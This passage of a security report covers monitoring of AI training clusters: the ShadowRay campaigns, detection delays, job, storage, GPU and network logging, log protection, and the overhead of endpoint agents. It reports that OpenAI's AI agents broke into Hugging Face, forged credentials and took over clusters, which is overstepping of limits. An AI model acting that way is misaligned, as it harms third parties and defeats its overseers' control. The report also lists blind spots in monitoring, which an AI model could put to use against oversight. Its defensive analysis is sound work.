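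Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues describe a slightly wider scope, from 26 June, but almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Their scope did not include OpenAI's earlier warnings, its own investigation or the later compromise of its infrastructure. The evidence for what OpenAI's agents did is therefore stronger than the evidence for how its staff handled the alerts, which comes from OpenAI.

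### ShadowRay and the theft of computing power

The largest known campaigns against AI clusters used a much simpler way in through Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI work across many machines. Ray's interface for submitting jobs did not require a password because its developer, Anyscale, intended it for closed networks. Anyone who could reach an exposed cluster could run programs on it.

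In March 2024 the Israeli security company Oligo Security reported that attackers had spent about seven months breaking into compute clusters through Anyscale's Ray software, which did not require a password. Oligo named the campaign ShadowRay and found hundreds of compromised clusters. The attackers had installed cryptocurrency miners on many of them and could also reach credentials for databases and cloud accounts. Anyscale said the missing password was part of the design and disputed that it was a vulnerability. Oligo argued that this dispute had kept the problem out of the results of many security scanners, so owners who relied on them had no warning.

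Oligo described a second campaign in November 2025. By then more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. The number actually taken over is unknown. The attackers used hijacked clusters to find and infect others, and again mined cryptocurrency on the GPUs. They kept their instructions on GitLab and moved to GitHub after GitLab removed them. Oligo believed the campaign had been running since September 2024, more than a year before it was found.

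In both campaigns, an outside security company issued the public warning. The intruders had submitted work through Ray's normal interface, so the cluster handled it like any other job. An owner could have caught it by comparing the running jobs with those that staff had submitted, but probably nobody makes that comparison on a cluster left open to the internet by mistake.

### How long detection took

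The timing of these cases is better documented than that of most of the supercomputer intrusions, and they show that the first alert can come long before anyone acts on it.

| Intrusion | Hostile activity began | First known signal | Action against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray clusters, first campaign | September 2023 | Oligo's report, March 2024 | Left to each owner |
| Ray clusters, second campaign | Probably September 2024 | Oligo's discovery, November 2025 | Left to each owner |
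| OpenAI's Artifactory, first takeover | 26 June 2026 | Alert on 27 June | Server taken offline on 5 July |
| Hugging Face's production servers | 11 July 2026, 04:38 | Signals during the attack | Network access cut on 13 July |
| OpenAI's Artifactory, forged credentials | 13 July 2026, 08:46 | Alert on 19 July, 12:03 | Tests stopped from 17:37 on 19 July |

At OpenAI in June, the tool took about a day and the organisation took another eight, so better sensors would have saved at most the first day. Many owners of exposed Ray clusters, by contrast, had no sensors that would have alerted them. The agents at Hugging Face gained control of several clusters in less than 13 hours, so a team that reads its weekend alerts on Monday morning would be too late to stop an intruder that fast.

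As in the supercomputer cases, the dates come from incidents with conspicuous intruders, so they probably make the defenders look better than they are. The agents made thousands of attempts and overloaded a server.

None of these cases involved a confirmed theft of frontier weights. Hugging Face found no effect on the models its customers use, and OpenAI's account of what the agents took from Hugging Face does not mention weights. The compromise of OpenAI's own research environment is harder to judge. The agents controlled a cluster and held hundreds of secrets, and although OpenAI reported no copying of weights, it did not describe a search for signs of it. Oligo warned that intruders could copy or alter models stored on the Ray clusters, but it did not identify a frontier developer among the victims.

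## What can be recorded: jobs, storage, accelerators and network traffic

The search for a copied model depends on security telemetry, the records that show who did what, to which file or machine, from where and when. Clusters produce enormous amounts of telemetry, but engineers collect most of it to measure performance. *The importance and need for system monitoring and analysis in HPC operations* (Ciorba, 2018) surveys the tools for each layer of a supercomputer and describes administrators' interest in the data as mainly operational, for example in availability and fair use.

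Performance monitoring and security monitoring often use the same counters, but performance monitoring can average them. The management hardware on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, sent 460,000 power and temperature readings a second. According to *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026), engineers reduced these to statistics for 10-second windows, and a year of compressed data took 8.5 terabytes. Those statistics are detailed enough for managing cooling, but an average number of file reads would be nearly useless to an investigator because it doesn't show which account read which file.

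The records that identify people are among the smallest. *Navigating Exascale Operational Data Analytics* (Shin, Osborne and colleagues) reports that Oak Ridge collects about 3.3 terabytes from the storage system and 537 gigabytes of power and temperature readings each day, but only 8.64 gigabytes of system logs and events and 11 megabytes from the job scheduler. The scheduler's records link every job to a user and a set of nodes, and deleting them would free very little disk space.

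### Logins and jobs

A login node records the account, time, source address and method of each login. SSH also logs a fingerprint of the key, so an investigator can tell which of a user's keys someone used. These records do not show whether the person logging in was the account's owner. Anyone with root on the login node can edit them, and the intruders of May 2020 brought a program to do this. Many organisations check passwords and second factors on a separate identity server, whose records survive unless the intruder reaches that server too.

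The Linux audit system can record what happens after a login. According to documentation from the software company SUSE, it links each process to the ID of the user who started it. This matters most for administrators, who may all work as root. The system keeps the original login ID when someone switches to root, so it can tell one administrator from another. SUSE warns against changing a user's ID, because old records then become hard to search. Heavier monitoring of processes is also possible, with some loss of speed.

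Slurm's accounting database contains each job's ID, user, project, nodes, requested resources, and start and end times. It does not list the files a job opened or the machines it contacted. The user chooses the job's name. Slurm saves the job's script only if an administrator turns that option on. Database administrators can change the entries.

On a Kubernetes cluster, the equivalent record is the audit log of the API server, the program that receives instructions for the whole cluster. Each entry can include the account, the action, the object it affected and the address it came from. The server keeps no audit log unless administrators write a policy that sets the level of detail. The log records requests to open a shell inside a running container, but not the commands typed there. If many programs share one service account, administrators cannot tell from the log which one made a request.

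Isolating jobs makes them easier to trace. *A Security Monitoring Framework For Virtualization Based HEP Infrastructures* (Gomez Ramirez, Martinez Pedreira and colleagues, 2017) describes a five-node test site built for the computing grid of ALICE, an experiment at CERN. The test site ran each job in its own container, partly to keep its logs, system calls and resource use separate from those of other jobs.

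### Files and objects

Many supercomputers store files in Lustre, a parallel file system that spreads each file's contents over many servers. A separate metadata server holds the files' names, permissions and locations. It also keeps a changelog, which Lustre's developers first built so that other software could track file changes. *Lustre Audit with Changelogs* (Buisson, 2017) proposed using the changelog for security as well, because it is central and already part of Lustre. It lacked some of the necessary information, so Buisson and others wrote patches to record the user, the client machine's address, and the opening and closing of files. *Flexible changelog format* (Doreau, 2016) had already added the job ID.

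Buisson's sample record of a refused attempt to open a file contains the time to the nanosecond, the file's internal ID, the user and group numbers, the client's address and the kind of access requested. Lustre does not record refused attempts by default, so a centre that has not turned this recording on may miss an intruder trying one protected file after another.

The sample also contains no file name. An investigator can normally look up the name from the file's internal ID, but not after the file is deleted, and training runs routinely delete old checkpoints. The record of the file's creation includes both the name and the ID, so defenders need to keep that record as long as they keep the records of reads.

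A larger gap is that the metadata server records that a client opened and closed a file but not how much of it the client read, because the contents travel directly between the storage servers and the client. A program that checks the first few bytes of a checkpoint leaves the same two entries as one that copies all of it. Traces from the storage servers could help, but they are much larger. *STREAM*, by Adamson, Osborne and colleagues, reports that traces of requests to one Oak Ridge file system averaged 111,000 messages and 43 mebibytes a second in May 2023.

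Even the changelog slows the file system somewhat. When Buisson ran 32 client machines against a metadata server at full load, writing the changelog became the bottleneck. He suggested putting it on a separate device or in memory. Other designs reduce logging work by merging entries. HPE's *Common Features of Audit Logs for File System, Table, and Stream Operations* describes a setting under which three reads of one file by the same client within six minutes produce a single entry. An investigator would still learn that the client had read the file, but not how often. According to IBM's *JSON attributes in file audit logging*, the file audit log of IBM's parallel file system usefully records the file's path as well as the node and the kind of event.

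AI data centers also use object storage heavily. Its two basic operations, as Guo and Tomlinson describe them, are storing an object and retrieving it. Its access log can be more useful than a Lustre changelog because every retrieval passes through a service that can record the requester, the object's name and the number of bytes sent. A large download usually consists of many partial requests, so the investigator has to add up the bytes from each. Owners also have to turn this logging on. Amazon's S3, for example, does not log individual reads by default. Even with logging on, Amazon does not guarantee that S3's basic access logs are complete.

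### Accelerators and management controllers

NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) collects readings from the GPUs in a cluster, including utilisation, memory use, power, temperature, errors and traffic to the rest of the server. Ordinary users can read many of the same values. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) read 20 values ten times a second from one GPU on a university cluster, without administrator rights. One of its tests imitated the theft of a model by repeatedly copying a gigabyte from the GPU's memory to the server's.

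Such copying raises the counter for traffic between the GPU and the server, but so does every checkpoint, because the job must move the weights out of the GPUs before saving them. A rise is suspicious only when an analyst knows that no checkpoint was due. GPU readings do not include file names, and a defender can link them to a user only by matching them with the scheduler's records.

An intruder with root on the node can falsify these readings. Researchers studying how outside inspectors might verify what a cluster's owner is doing have run into the same problem. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, noted that current GPUs provide little telemetry that an inspector can trust. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) says the main weakness of on-chip counters is that software under the operator's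 control reads them. The study instead used a current probe clipped to the power supply of a single GPU to record 1,610 traces, 680 of them from deliberate attempts at deception.

Clusters already have a cruder version of this probe. The baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on a server's motherboard, works independently of the operating system. It lets administrators restart the server remotely, and it measures power, temperature and fan speed. On Summit, the BMCs sent readings every second, with an average delay of 4.1 seconds. If a node's software reports idle GPUs while its BMC measures heavy power use, one of them must be wrong. *INSIGHT-HPC* (Kadel, Li and Chen, 2026) compared a third source, the power units that feed each server, to look for faults rather than intruders.

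A BMC measures the whole server, so its readings cannot show who is using the server. The BMC is also a target, because it can change firmware settings and control how the server starts. Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses, including leaked credentials and interfaces that allow full remote access. Defenders therefore need to record logins to the BMC as well as its sensor readings.

### Connections and packets

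A flow record lists a network connection's two addresses, ports, protocol, start time, duration, and packet and byte counts. Routers and switches produce these records, so an intruder who controls only a server cannot change them. The records do not include the data transferred or identify the account responsible. If users go through a shared gateway, the outside half of the connection appears under the gateway's address.

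Busy switches often examine only a sample of packets, such as one in 1,000. At that rate, a connection of *n* packets has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of appearing in the sample, or about 2% for a short connection of 20 packets. A terabyte sent in packets of about 1,400 bytes takes about 700 million packets, of which the switch would sample about 700,000. That is enough to estimate the total size to within a fraction of 1%. Sampling is therefore adequate for measuring large transfers but is likely to miss a short login or a command sent to a hidden program.

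For more detail, defenders inspect the packets. Research networks often use Zeek, a free program that researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory began in the 1990s as Bro. It writes one line for each connection and further logs for protocols it recognises, all linked by a connection ID. Zeek can extract addresses, file types and sometimes file fingerprints from unencrypted web traffic, but it gets little more than the software versions and the type of encryption from an SSH connection.

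A link of 100 gigabits per second can carry 45 terabytes an hour. McRonald (2023), in *"Zeeking" at 100 Gigabits*, described how the University of Victoria in Canada monitors such a link to its research network. Affordable equipment handles about 10 gigabits per second, so the university splits the traffic among ten servers. They log about 10 million connections an hour, which comes to 10 gigabytes of compressed logs a day. On larger networks, the two directions of a connection may take different routes, so a sensor receives only half of it. ESnet (2020), which connects US national laboratories, reported on a pilot project to adapt Zeek, the monitoring software, to such split connections.

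Berkeley Lab made inspection affordable by excluding most of the contents of its largest transfers. *100G Intrusion Detection* (Stoffer, Sharma and Krous, 2015) describes a system of five servers running 50 copies of Bro, which cost less than 400,000 dollars. The system inspected a duplicate of the traffic, so it could not slow the original. A few very large transfers made up most of the volume. When Bro detected one, it signalled the switch to stop sending that transfer's contents for inspection. This reduced the load from an average of about 10 gigabits per second to about 1.

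The flows set aside were connections larger than 2 gigabytes and those using GridFTP, a protocol for bulk scientific data. The thresholds have varied, and Berkeley Lab's *100G Monitoring at LBNL* (2015) gives 128 megabytes for web and SSH traffic and 2 megabytes for GridFTP. Stoffer and colleagues described the flows as uninteresting and no security risk. That was a sensible judgement for a laboratory that does unclassified research and mainly needs to notice scans and break-ins, which can usually be detected early in a connection. But on a cluster that holds secret weights, the flows set aside would include the most serious theft, that of the weights themselves.

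The Berkeley switch still passed on the packets that open and close a connection, which reduces the risk because Bro could log the total size and duration of each transfer, such as 154 megabytes over 281 seconds in one example. Bro also inspected the contents of each transfer until it set the connection aside. It did not inspect the rest, although it could have read some of it, because the large transfers included unencrypted FTP and HTTP connections.

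A newer version of the method may lose more information. *Addressing the Elephant in the Traffic* (Typanski and Grashöfer, 2026) presents a program, still in development, that discards packets before they reach Zeek. In laboratory tests with about 88% encrypted traffic, discarding packets this way raised Zeek's capacity by 7% to 38%. The program's rules can cover any connection larger than a megabyte. Zeek then receives nothing further from that connection and logs it as timed out. The log shows the connection's full size only if the program supplies it separately. Before relying on such a system, a defender should send a terabyte through it and check that the log records a terabyte.

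Detection can also use the overall features of each traffic stream, as *ThunderSecure* (Gong, Altunay and Demar) does for 100-gigabit research networks. Flow records are especially important for data transfer nodes, because research centres often put these outside the firewall to keep transfers fast.

### RDMA and the limits of network sensors

In ordinary networking, a program hands its data to the kernel, which applies the server's firewall rules before passing it to the network card. With RDMA, the kernel only helps set up the connection and make an area of memory available. The network card then moves the data itself, bypassing the firewall and, as *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) points out, every other security feature in the operating system. When one node reads another's memory, the second node's processor is not involved, so no program there can log the read. A monitor on the node can record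 that someone set up a connection, but not the data sent over it.

Whether sensors elsewhere on the network can read its traffic depends on the network technology. InfiniBand, common in supercomputers, has its own packet format and switches, so sensors built for Ethernet cannot read it. RoCE carries RDMA over Ethernet, and *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) explains that its second version wraps each message in an ordinary UDP/IP packet. An Ethernet switch can therefore produce flow records for RoCE and copy its packets to a sensor. RDMA has no built-in encryption, so a sensor that understands the format could also read the contents.

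Inspecting traffic with Bro is impractical on a training network because of the volume. In 2015, Stoffer and colleagues suggested starting with one copy of Bro for each gigabit per second of traffic. By that rule, a single node in Lablup's cluster, with 3.2 terabits per second of bandwidth, would need 3,200 copies. Processors have become faster since then, but a large cluster has thousands of such nodes.

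Each port on the fabric, the network that links the nodes, counts errors and the bytes and packets it sends and receives. Ciorba lists ordinary system tools that collect these counters on the nodes. It is safer to read them from the switches, because an intruder with root on a node could falsify the node's copy. The counters show how much data passed through a port, but not which file it came from, which account requested it or, on a shared network, where it went.

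Port counters are more useful when the port carries little other traffic. Suppose someone reads a 200-gigabyte checkpoint on a node that is training a model and using half of its 3.2 terabits per second of bandwidth. The node moves about 6 terabytes in 30 seconds, so the read adds only about 3% to the counter over that time. The same read would be obvious on a separate storage network that is nearly idle between checkpoints, as Lablup's was.

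### One checkpoint, three readers

Suppose recovery software reads a 200-gigabyte checkpoint to restart a failed training job. On the same night, an administrator reads the same checkpoint while moving files to new storage, and a thief reads it using the account of a researcher who has permission to access it. The table shows the records each would leave.

| Record | Recovery job | Administrator | Stolen account |
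|---|---|---|---|
| Storage log | Training account, node 212, job 48213 | Root, a storage server, no job | Researcher's account, node 377, job 48219 |
| Scheduler | 60 nodes, started after a failure | No entry | One node, started at 02:10:00 |
| Login and audit records | No login; software submitted the job | Named administrator, second factor, management network | Login at 01:52 from a new address |
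| GPU counters | Nearly full use within half an hour | No GPUs | Idle |
| Flow records | Storage network only | 200 GB to the new storage system | 200 GB to a data transfer node, then to an outside address |

In the storage log, the thief's read looks more normal than the administrator's. The thief's account is allowed to read the file and the job ID is genuine, while the administrator's read has no job attached. A rule that raised an alert for every read without a job would therefore miss the theft and raise a false alarm about the administrator.

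The other records distinguish them. The thief's job used one node and left its GPUs idle, the login came from a new address, and the data left the cluster. Each of these can be innocent, since researchers travel, convert checkpoints to other formats without using GPUs, and send files to partners. All four together would justify calling the researcher at once. If the thief had worked from the researcher's own laptop, the login would have looked normal, and the analyst would have had to rely on the job and the data's destination.

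In the administrator's case, the storage log contains only "root", so the analyst needs the audit records to identify the administrator. The analyst can then ask that person, or look for an approved plan to move the files.

These comparisons work only if the clocks agree, and Lustre's nanosecond timestamps don't help if the clock is wrong. Suppose another user's job on node 377 ended at 02:09:50, and the thief's job opened the checkpoint at 02:10:05. If the storage server's clock is 30 seconds slow, the log puts the read at 02:09:35, during the other user's job. The user ID in the log then doesn't match the scheduler's record, and the analyst may spend hours looking for a break-in on a node where none took place. If both jobs used a shared service account, nothing would reveal the mistake.

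Kadel and colleagues had a similar problem combining readings from BMCs, Slurm and power units, which arrived at different rates and with timestamps that did not always match. They built a table with one row per node per minute. That is precise enough to detect a failing fan, but one row can cover two jobs that used the node within the same minute.

A job ID in the storage record avoids most of this guesswork, but two clusters that share a file system may both have a job 48219, so the record also needs the cluster's name. The client machine supplies the ID, so the analyst should check that the scheduler had assigned that machine to that job. Object stores usually record no job ID, which leaves only the account, the address and the time to identify the job.

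### Log volume for 10,000 nodes

No published source gives the total for a 10,000-node AI cluster, but figures from smaller systems allow a rough estimate. Two of the rows below use Summit's rates, scaled up from its roughly 4,600 nodes. The numbers of files opened, Kubernetes requests and outside links are assumptions.

| Record | Assumption | Gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|
| System logs | Summit's average rate per node | 180 |
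| File access | One file a second per node, two entries of 125 bytes each | 216 |
| Kubernetes audit log | 1,000 requests a second, 1 kilobyte each | 86 |
| GPU counters | Eight GPUs per node, 20 values every 30 seconds, 16 bytes each | 74 |
| BMC readings | Summit's rate per node, compressed | 50 |
| Outside connections | Four links like the University of Victoria's, compressed | 40 |
| Jobs and logins | Oak Ridge's scheduler volume, plus logins | Under 1 |

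The total is about 650 gigabytes a day, or nearly 240 terabytes a year, but several rows could be wrong by a factor of ten. If jobs opened ten small files a second on each node, file access alone would produce more than 2 terabytes a day. Summit's system logs came to about 84 gigabytes a day in 2023, whereas Shin and colleagues give less than 9 gigabytes for all system logs and events. Reading the GPU counters ten times a second would add about 22 terabytes a day.

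Even so, storage space is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Lablup's much smaller cluster could read from storage at 230 gigabytes per second, fast enough to read a day of these logs in about three seconds. The harder problems are recording file access without slowing the file system and keeping old logs in a form that analysts can search quickly.

Oak Ridge deals with the second problem by moving data through several stores. According to Shin and colleagues, the largest class of data, at about a terabyte a day, stays in a searchable database for a week, in cheaper object storage for five years and on tape indefinitely. A week is enough for most faults, but it would have been too short at Bath, where the intruders had probably been active for at least eight days before the first warning. It would also have been too short for the second campaign against Ray clusters, which ran for more than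 a year before anyone found it.

A defender could therefore keep logins, jobs, file access and outside connections searchable for at least a year, and reduce GPU and BMC readings to averages after about a month. The records kept in full, including the system and Kubernetes logs, would total about 190 terabytes, based on the figures above.

### Protecting the logs

Logs on a machine an intruder controls are weak evidence, so the first protection is to send them elsewhere within seconds. The receiving system should have its own administrators and credentials, and let the cluster's machines add records but not change or delete them. Some storage systems can enforce this by refusing to delete a file before a set date, even if an administrator asks.

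Defenders can also make changes to stored records detectable. The log server calculates a fingerprint of each batch of records and includes it in the next batch. If someone alters a record, the fingerprint of its batch no longer matches the copy in the next one. They could hide the change by recalculating the fingerprints from that batch onward, unless the defender regularly saves the latest fingerprint on a separate system.

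Lustre's changelog needs particular care because it is first written on the storage system. A patch by Niu (2015), titled *deny non-root user for changelog operations*, stopped ordinary users from reading or clearing it, but root can still do both. In Buisson's design, dedicated machines read the changelog and move it off the storage system for analysis. HPE's system holds new audit entries in memory for up to 10 seconds, or until it has 128 of them, so a crash could lose the most recent ones.

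These records are no help if an intruder stops or falsifies them before they leave the machine. A node that stops sending logs should attract attention, but the cause may be one of the daily hardware faults. The collection system can also fail. Adamson and colleagues described Oak Ridge's earlier connections between databases as prone to "silent failure". To distinguish these causes, a defender can compare independent sources. If the system logs stop while the BMC still measures full power and the scheduler still lists a running job, the node has not crashed, and the defender should find out why it stopped reporting.

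## Endpoint detection on GPU nodes and what it costs in speed

The most detailed records of an intruder's actions come from software on the node. On ordinary company servers, this is usually an endpoint detection and response (EDR) agent, which watches the programs on a machine, compares their behaviour with rules, and can stop them or cut the machine off from the network. Supercomputing centres often leave EDR agents off their compute nodes because they expect the agents to slow jobs. When the US government ordered its agencies to adopt EDR, Stacey (2023) told computing users at Argonne National Laboratory in *Belated January Newsletter* that CrowdStrike's commercial agent would go on desktops, servers and login nodes, but not on HPC compute nodes.

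### How an agent observes a Linux server

A Linux program has to make a system call to the kernel to open a file, start another program or make a network connection, and an endpoint detection agent can record that call. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ways of recording these calls.

One option is the Linux audit system, which is part of the kernel and passes its records to a program called auditd. It is designed for targeted audits and works less well for continuously recording a whole machine. A second option is a kernel module, which is code that an administrator loads into the running kernel. A module can record almost anything with little slowdown, but each kernel version needs its own build, and a bug can crash the machine.

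The third option is eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel. The kernel checks each program before running it and rejects any that might run forever or access memory they shouldn't. Houssel and colleagues consider eBPF the most promising of the three, and most newer tools use it.

Where the eBPF program attaches also matters. If it runs at the start of a system call, the kernel may still refuse the request, so the agent needs a second attachment at the end to learn the outcome. The kernel also has fixed points, called Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks, where security software can allow or deny an operation. An eBPF program placed last at such a hook runs only if all the others have allowed the operation, so a single attachment is enough.

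Agents rarely record every system call, because a busy node makes thousands a second. They mostly record program launches (with the parent program, user and container), access to sensitive files, network connections and changes of user.

### From an event to a response

Suppose a worker program prepares uploaded data for training, and a malicious file makes it start a command shell. The agent's eBPF program, which runs in the kernel, writes the event to a memory buffer. The agent's user-space process reads the buffer, adds the container's name and checks the event against its rules. The event matches a rule for shells started by data workers, which don't normally start shells, so the agent sends an alert to the SIEM.

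OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face through a worker of this kind. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, later matched its rules to each stage of the attack. The most useful rules detected a worker starting a shell or a download tool, a program collecting passwords and keys, later use of those keys, and a connection to an unusual address. Elastic advises keeping these rules on even for approved AI agents. It tested part of its system on mock data built from public accounts, so this is weaker evidence than a test on the original records. Hugging Face's own tools produced signals during the attack, so rules alone would not have been enough.

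An agent can respond inside the kernel or outside it. *DenyRoot* (Holanda Rusu, 2026), a talk from the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, describes a tool that does both. The tool attaches to the LSM hook that the kernel calls when it prepares new credentials for a process. If an unauthorised user tries to become root, the tool blocks the attempt at that hook. A separate program outside the kernel can then kill the process, end all the user's sessions and block further logins.

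A response from outside the kernel is slower because the kernel does not wait for it, but the delay can be very short. *eBPF-PATROL* (2025) reports an average of 23 microseconds between intercepting a system call and deciding what to do about it.

Many EDR products can also isolate a machine from the network. If a false positive triggers isolation, it disrupts far more work on a training node than on a laptop, because the whole job stops when one node disappears. Lablup's cluster saved a checkpoint every 2 hours and 13 minutes, so wrongly isolating one node would have wasted, on average, more than an hour of work on all 60 nodes. InfoQ recommends introducing eBPF tools in phases, so that they first observe, then alert, and only then block.

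### Open tools and commercial agents

Falco and Tetragon are widely used open-source tools that InfoQ considers ready for production. Falco checks events against rules and raises alerts, but leaves blocking to other software. Administrators write Tetragon's policies in a text file, and Tetragon turns them into eBPF programs. It can enforce the policies as well as record violations. In the comparison by Houssel and colleagues, only Tetragon and a similar tool, Tracee, also recorded Kubernetes events, which helps an analyst connect a process to its job.

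According to Stanford University IT, CrowdStrike's Falcon agent uploads a record of program launches, network connections and other events to the company's cloud, which searches it for threats. The agent continues to protect an offline machine. Customers get rules and statistical models from a company that observes attacks on many organisations.

In return, information about the cluster's programs and connections goes to an outside company, and the nodes need some route to that company's servers. A developer that keeps its training cluster off the internet may refuse both. With an open tool, the records can stay in-house, but the developer's own staff have to write and adjust the rules.

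The volume of records is manageable if the policies are narrow. Cisco reported 130,000 to 160,000 Tetragon events a day from an installation of ten servers, four of them with GPUs. Even if all ten contributed, that is at least 13,000 events per server, and 10,000 nodes at that rate would produce 130 million a day. Cisco's GPUs were running inference. A training node would probably produce fewer events because it starts fewer programs.

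### Why small delays matter in synchronized jobs

The objection to agents on compute nodes is that a delay on one GPU can delay the others in a parallel job. GPUs in a training job calculate separately and then combine their results. *Efficient AllReduce with Stragglers* (2025) explains that most of the libraries that do this, including NVIDIA's, make every GPU in the group wait until the last one is ready.

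Suppose each of N nodes independently has probability p of being delayed during a step. The probability that all of them finish on time is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the probability that the step is late is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Nodes | p = 0.00001 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.008% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 60 | 0.06% | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

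An event that delays each node once in 10,000 steps would delay fewer than one step in 1,000 on an eight-node test system, but almost two-thirds of the steps on a 10,000-node cluster.

The formula gives the frequency of delays, but the lost time also depends on how often the nodes synchronize. For example, an agent that wakes every 30 seconds and occupies the processor for 15 milliseconds uses 0.05% of each node's time. If 10,000 nodes wake at different moments and synchronize every 20 seconds, the job waits about 15 milliseconds at each synchronization and loses less than 0.1% of its time. If they synchronize every 20 milliseconds, p is about 0.00067 and more than 99% of the intervals contain a delay. Nearly every interval then takes 35 milliseconds, and the job runs at 57% of its speed without the agent.

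ASCI Q, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that was then the second fastest in the world, had a similar problem. In *The Case of the Missing Supercomputer Performance*, Petrini, Kerbyson and Pakin (2003) investigated why a physics program called SAGE took twice as long as their model predicted on 4,096 processors. Background activity took no more than 2.5% of any processor's time, but it interrupted different nodes at different moments. One source was a resource manager that ran for 15 to 18 milliseconds every 30 seconds.

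The researchers removed about ten background programs, ran one monitoring program half as often, and moved others onto a few nodes that the job didn't use. SAGE then ran about twice as fast. They also found that short, frequent interruptions on every node slowed closely synchronized programs more than long, rare interruptions on a few nodes did. An agent that runs briefly on every node causes the first kind of interruption.

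AI training is in some respects less exposed than SAGE to brief interruptions. A training step on Meta's large clusters takes about 20 seconds. It contains many smaller exchanges, but the most frequent ones usually involve small groups of GPUs. The processor also queues work for the GPUs in advance, so a GPU may stay busy while an agent briefly interrupts the processor. But a delay in one group can spread. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) describes how one late batch in a pipeline, where GPUs pass work from one to the next, can delay the whole step.

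The same study found that 42.5% of the training jobs it examined were at least 10% slower because of slow workers. Much of the interference is unrelated to security. *SIGMA* (2025) traced some interruptions to Linux clearing old data from memory and to Python's garbage collection. These slowdowns make it hard to measure the effect of an agent that slows a node by a fraction of a percent. Some of the agent's delay may also have no effect on training speed, because a small delay on one node doesn't lengthen a step when every node is already waiting for a slower machine.

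### Measured costs

According to Holanda Rusu, auditd slows scientific programs in several ways. The kernel checks each system call against auditd's rules, and processor cores may have to wait for access to the buffers that hold the records. When a buffer is full, the kernel pauses the program that made the call until auditd has emptied it. Sending the records over the network can also interfere with the job's own messages. *Are we there yet?* (2023) measured up to 821% overhead for a web server on single-core machines with auditd and similar collectors. The overhead fell as the number of cores rose, so that figure is a poor guide to GPU nodes, which have dozens of cores or more.

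Houssel and colleagues measured the overhead of eBPF on a 24-core server. Recording one kind of event with eBPF programs at LSM hooks added 0.9% to processor time in a network test, 1.1% in a test that started many programs, and 7.3% in a test that created many files. The overhead of recording program launches was 0.45% when recording was limited to one of two containers before the eBPF program ran, compared with 1.66% when the agent recorded everything and filtered it later.

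File operations show especially large percentage slowdowns in such tests, but the effect on a whole job can be small. In *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026), a monitor added between 61 and 432 nanoseconds to opening and closing a file, which normally took 1,318 nanoseconds, an increase of up to a third. At that rate, a job that opened 1,000 files a second on a node would lose at most 0.43 milliseconds of each second to the checks, or about 0.04% of one core's time.

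Reports of a system's speed should also state how many records it lost. Houssel and colleagues found that four systems that build graphs of related events lost 90% to 100% of the expected records in most tests. A fifth system, eAudit, lost none but added 12% to processor time in the file test. *eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms* (2026), a research review, reports a similar trade-off between speed and coverage, with overhead of less than 1% for simple packet filtering and 3% to 6% for more comprehensive security.

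CSCS has the best recent measurements from an HPC centre. In its preliminary tests, eBPF programs that monitored system calls caused slowdowns of up to 11%. Holanda Rusu therefore designed DenyRoot to monitor credential changes, which are much rarer, and its overhead was less than 0.25%. In tests with the molecular simulation program GROMACS, speeds with and without DenyRoot differed by no more than 0.04%. The largest of these tests used eight GPU nodes.

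An earlier test also stopped at eight nodes. In *Securing the Soft Underbelly of a Supercomputer with BPF Probes*, Wilson (2021) ran four eBPF scripts that watched for suspicious domain lookups, changes of user, SSH tunnels and outside connections. They logged all the simulated attacks, though with many duplicate and irrelevant entries. Performance fell by less than 1% on up to four nodes. On eight, the result ranged from a 1.62% loss to a 1.46% gain, depending on which runs Wilson compared. The benchmark was LINPACK, which Petrini and colleagues give as an example of a program that communicates rarely and suffers little from background noise. The test therefore could not show how much the scripts would slow closely synchronized jobs.

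Running eBPF code on GPU nodes can slow them very little. *NCCLbpf* (2026) placed eBPF policies, which tuned performance and did no security monitoring, inside the library that GPUs use to exchange data. The policies added 0.03% to the time for a 128-mebibyte exchange among eight GPUs, although the surrounding software added about 4% to the time for the smallest messages. *Host-Side Telemetry for Performance Diagnosis in Cloud and HPC GPU Infrastructure* (2025) used eBPF to find the causes of slow GPU work, but tested this only on single nodes.

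CrowdStrike advertises "zero performance impact" at CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs. CoreWeave's use of the agent is good evidence that a large GPU cloud finds its effect on performance acceptable, but it does not show how much the agent slows a synchronized job across thousands of nodes. None of the experiments above came close to that scale.

Guo and colleagues recommend that operators measure for themselves how much each security tool slows their jobs. A fair test would alternate full-size runs with and without the agent, because temperature and network traffic vary between runs and also affect speed. It should compare the slowest steps as well as the average, and count the records the agent lost.

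### Ways to reduce the cost

Reserving some processor cores for the agent keeps its work away from the job. On ASCI Q, leaving one of the four processors in each node idle made SAGE run 1.87 times as fast. GPU nodes have many more cores, and reserving two of them slows the job little because the GPUs do most of the arithmetic. But this separates only the part of the agent that runs outside the kernel. An eBPF program attached to a system call runs on the same core as the program that made the call, so the operator also has to keep such programs short and few.

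Another approach is to run different agents on different types of node. Guo and colleagues suggest separate security controls for external, internal and backend nodes. Full agents can run on login, management and data transfer nodes, where many people work and a small delay does not slow a training job. Compute nodes can run a light agent that records program launches, changes of user and new connections to outside machines. These events are rare during the main phase of training, so recording them should slow it very little.

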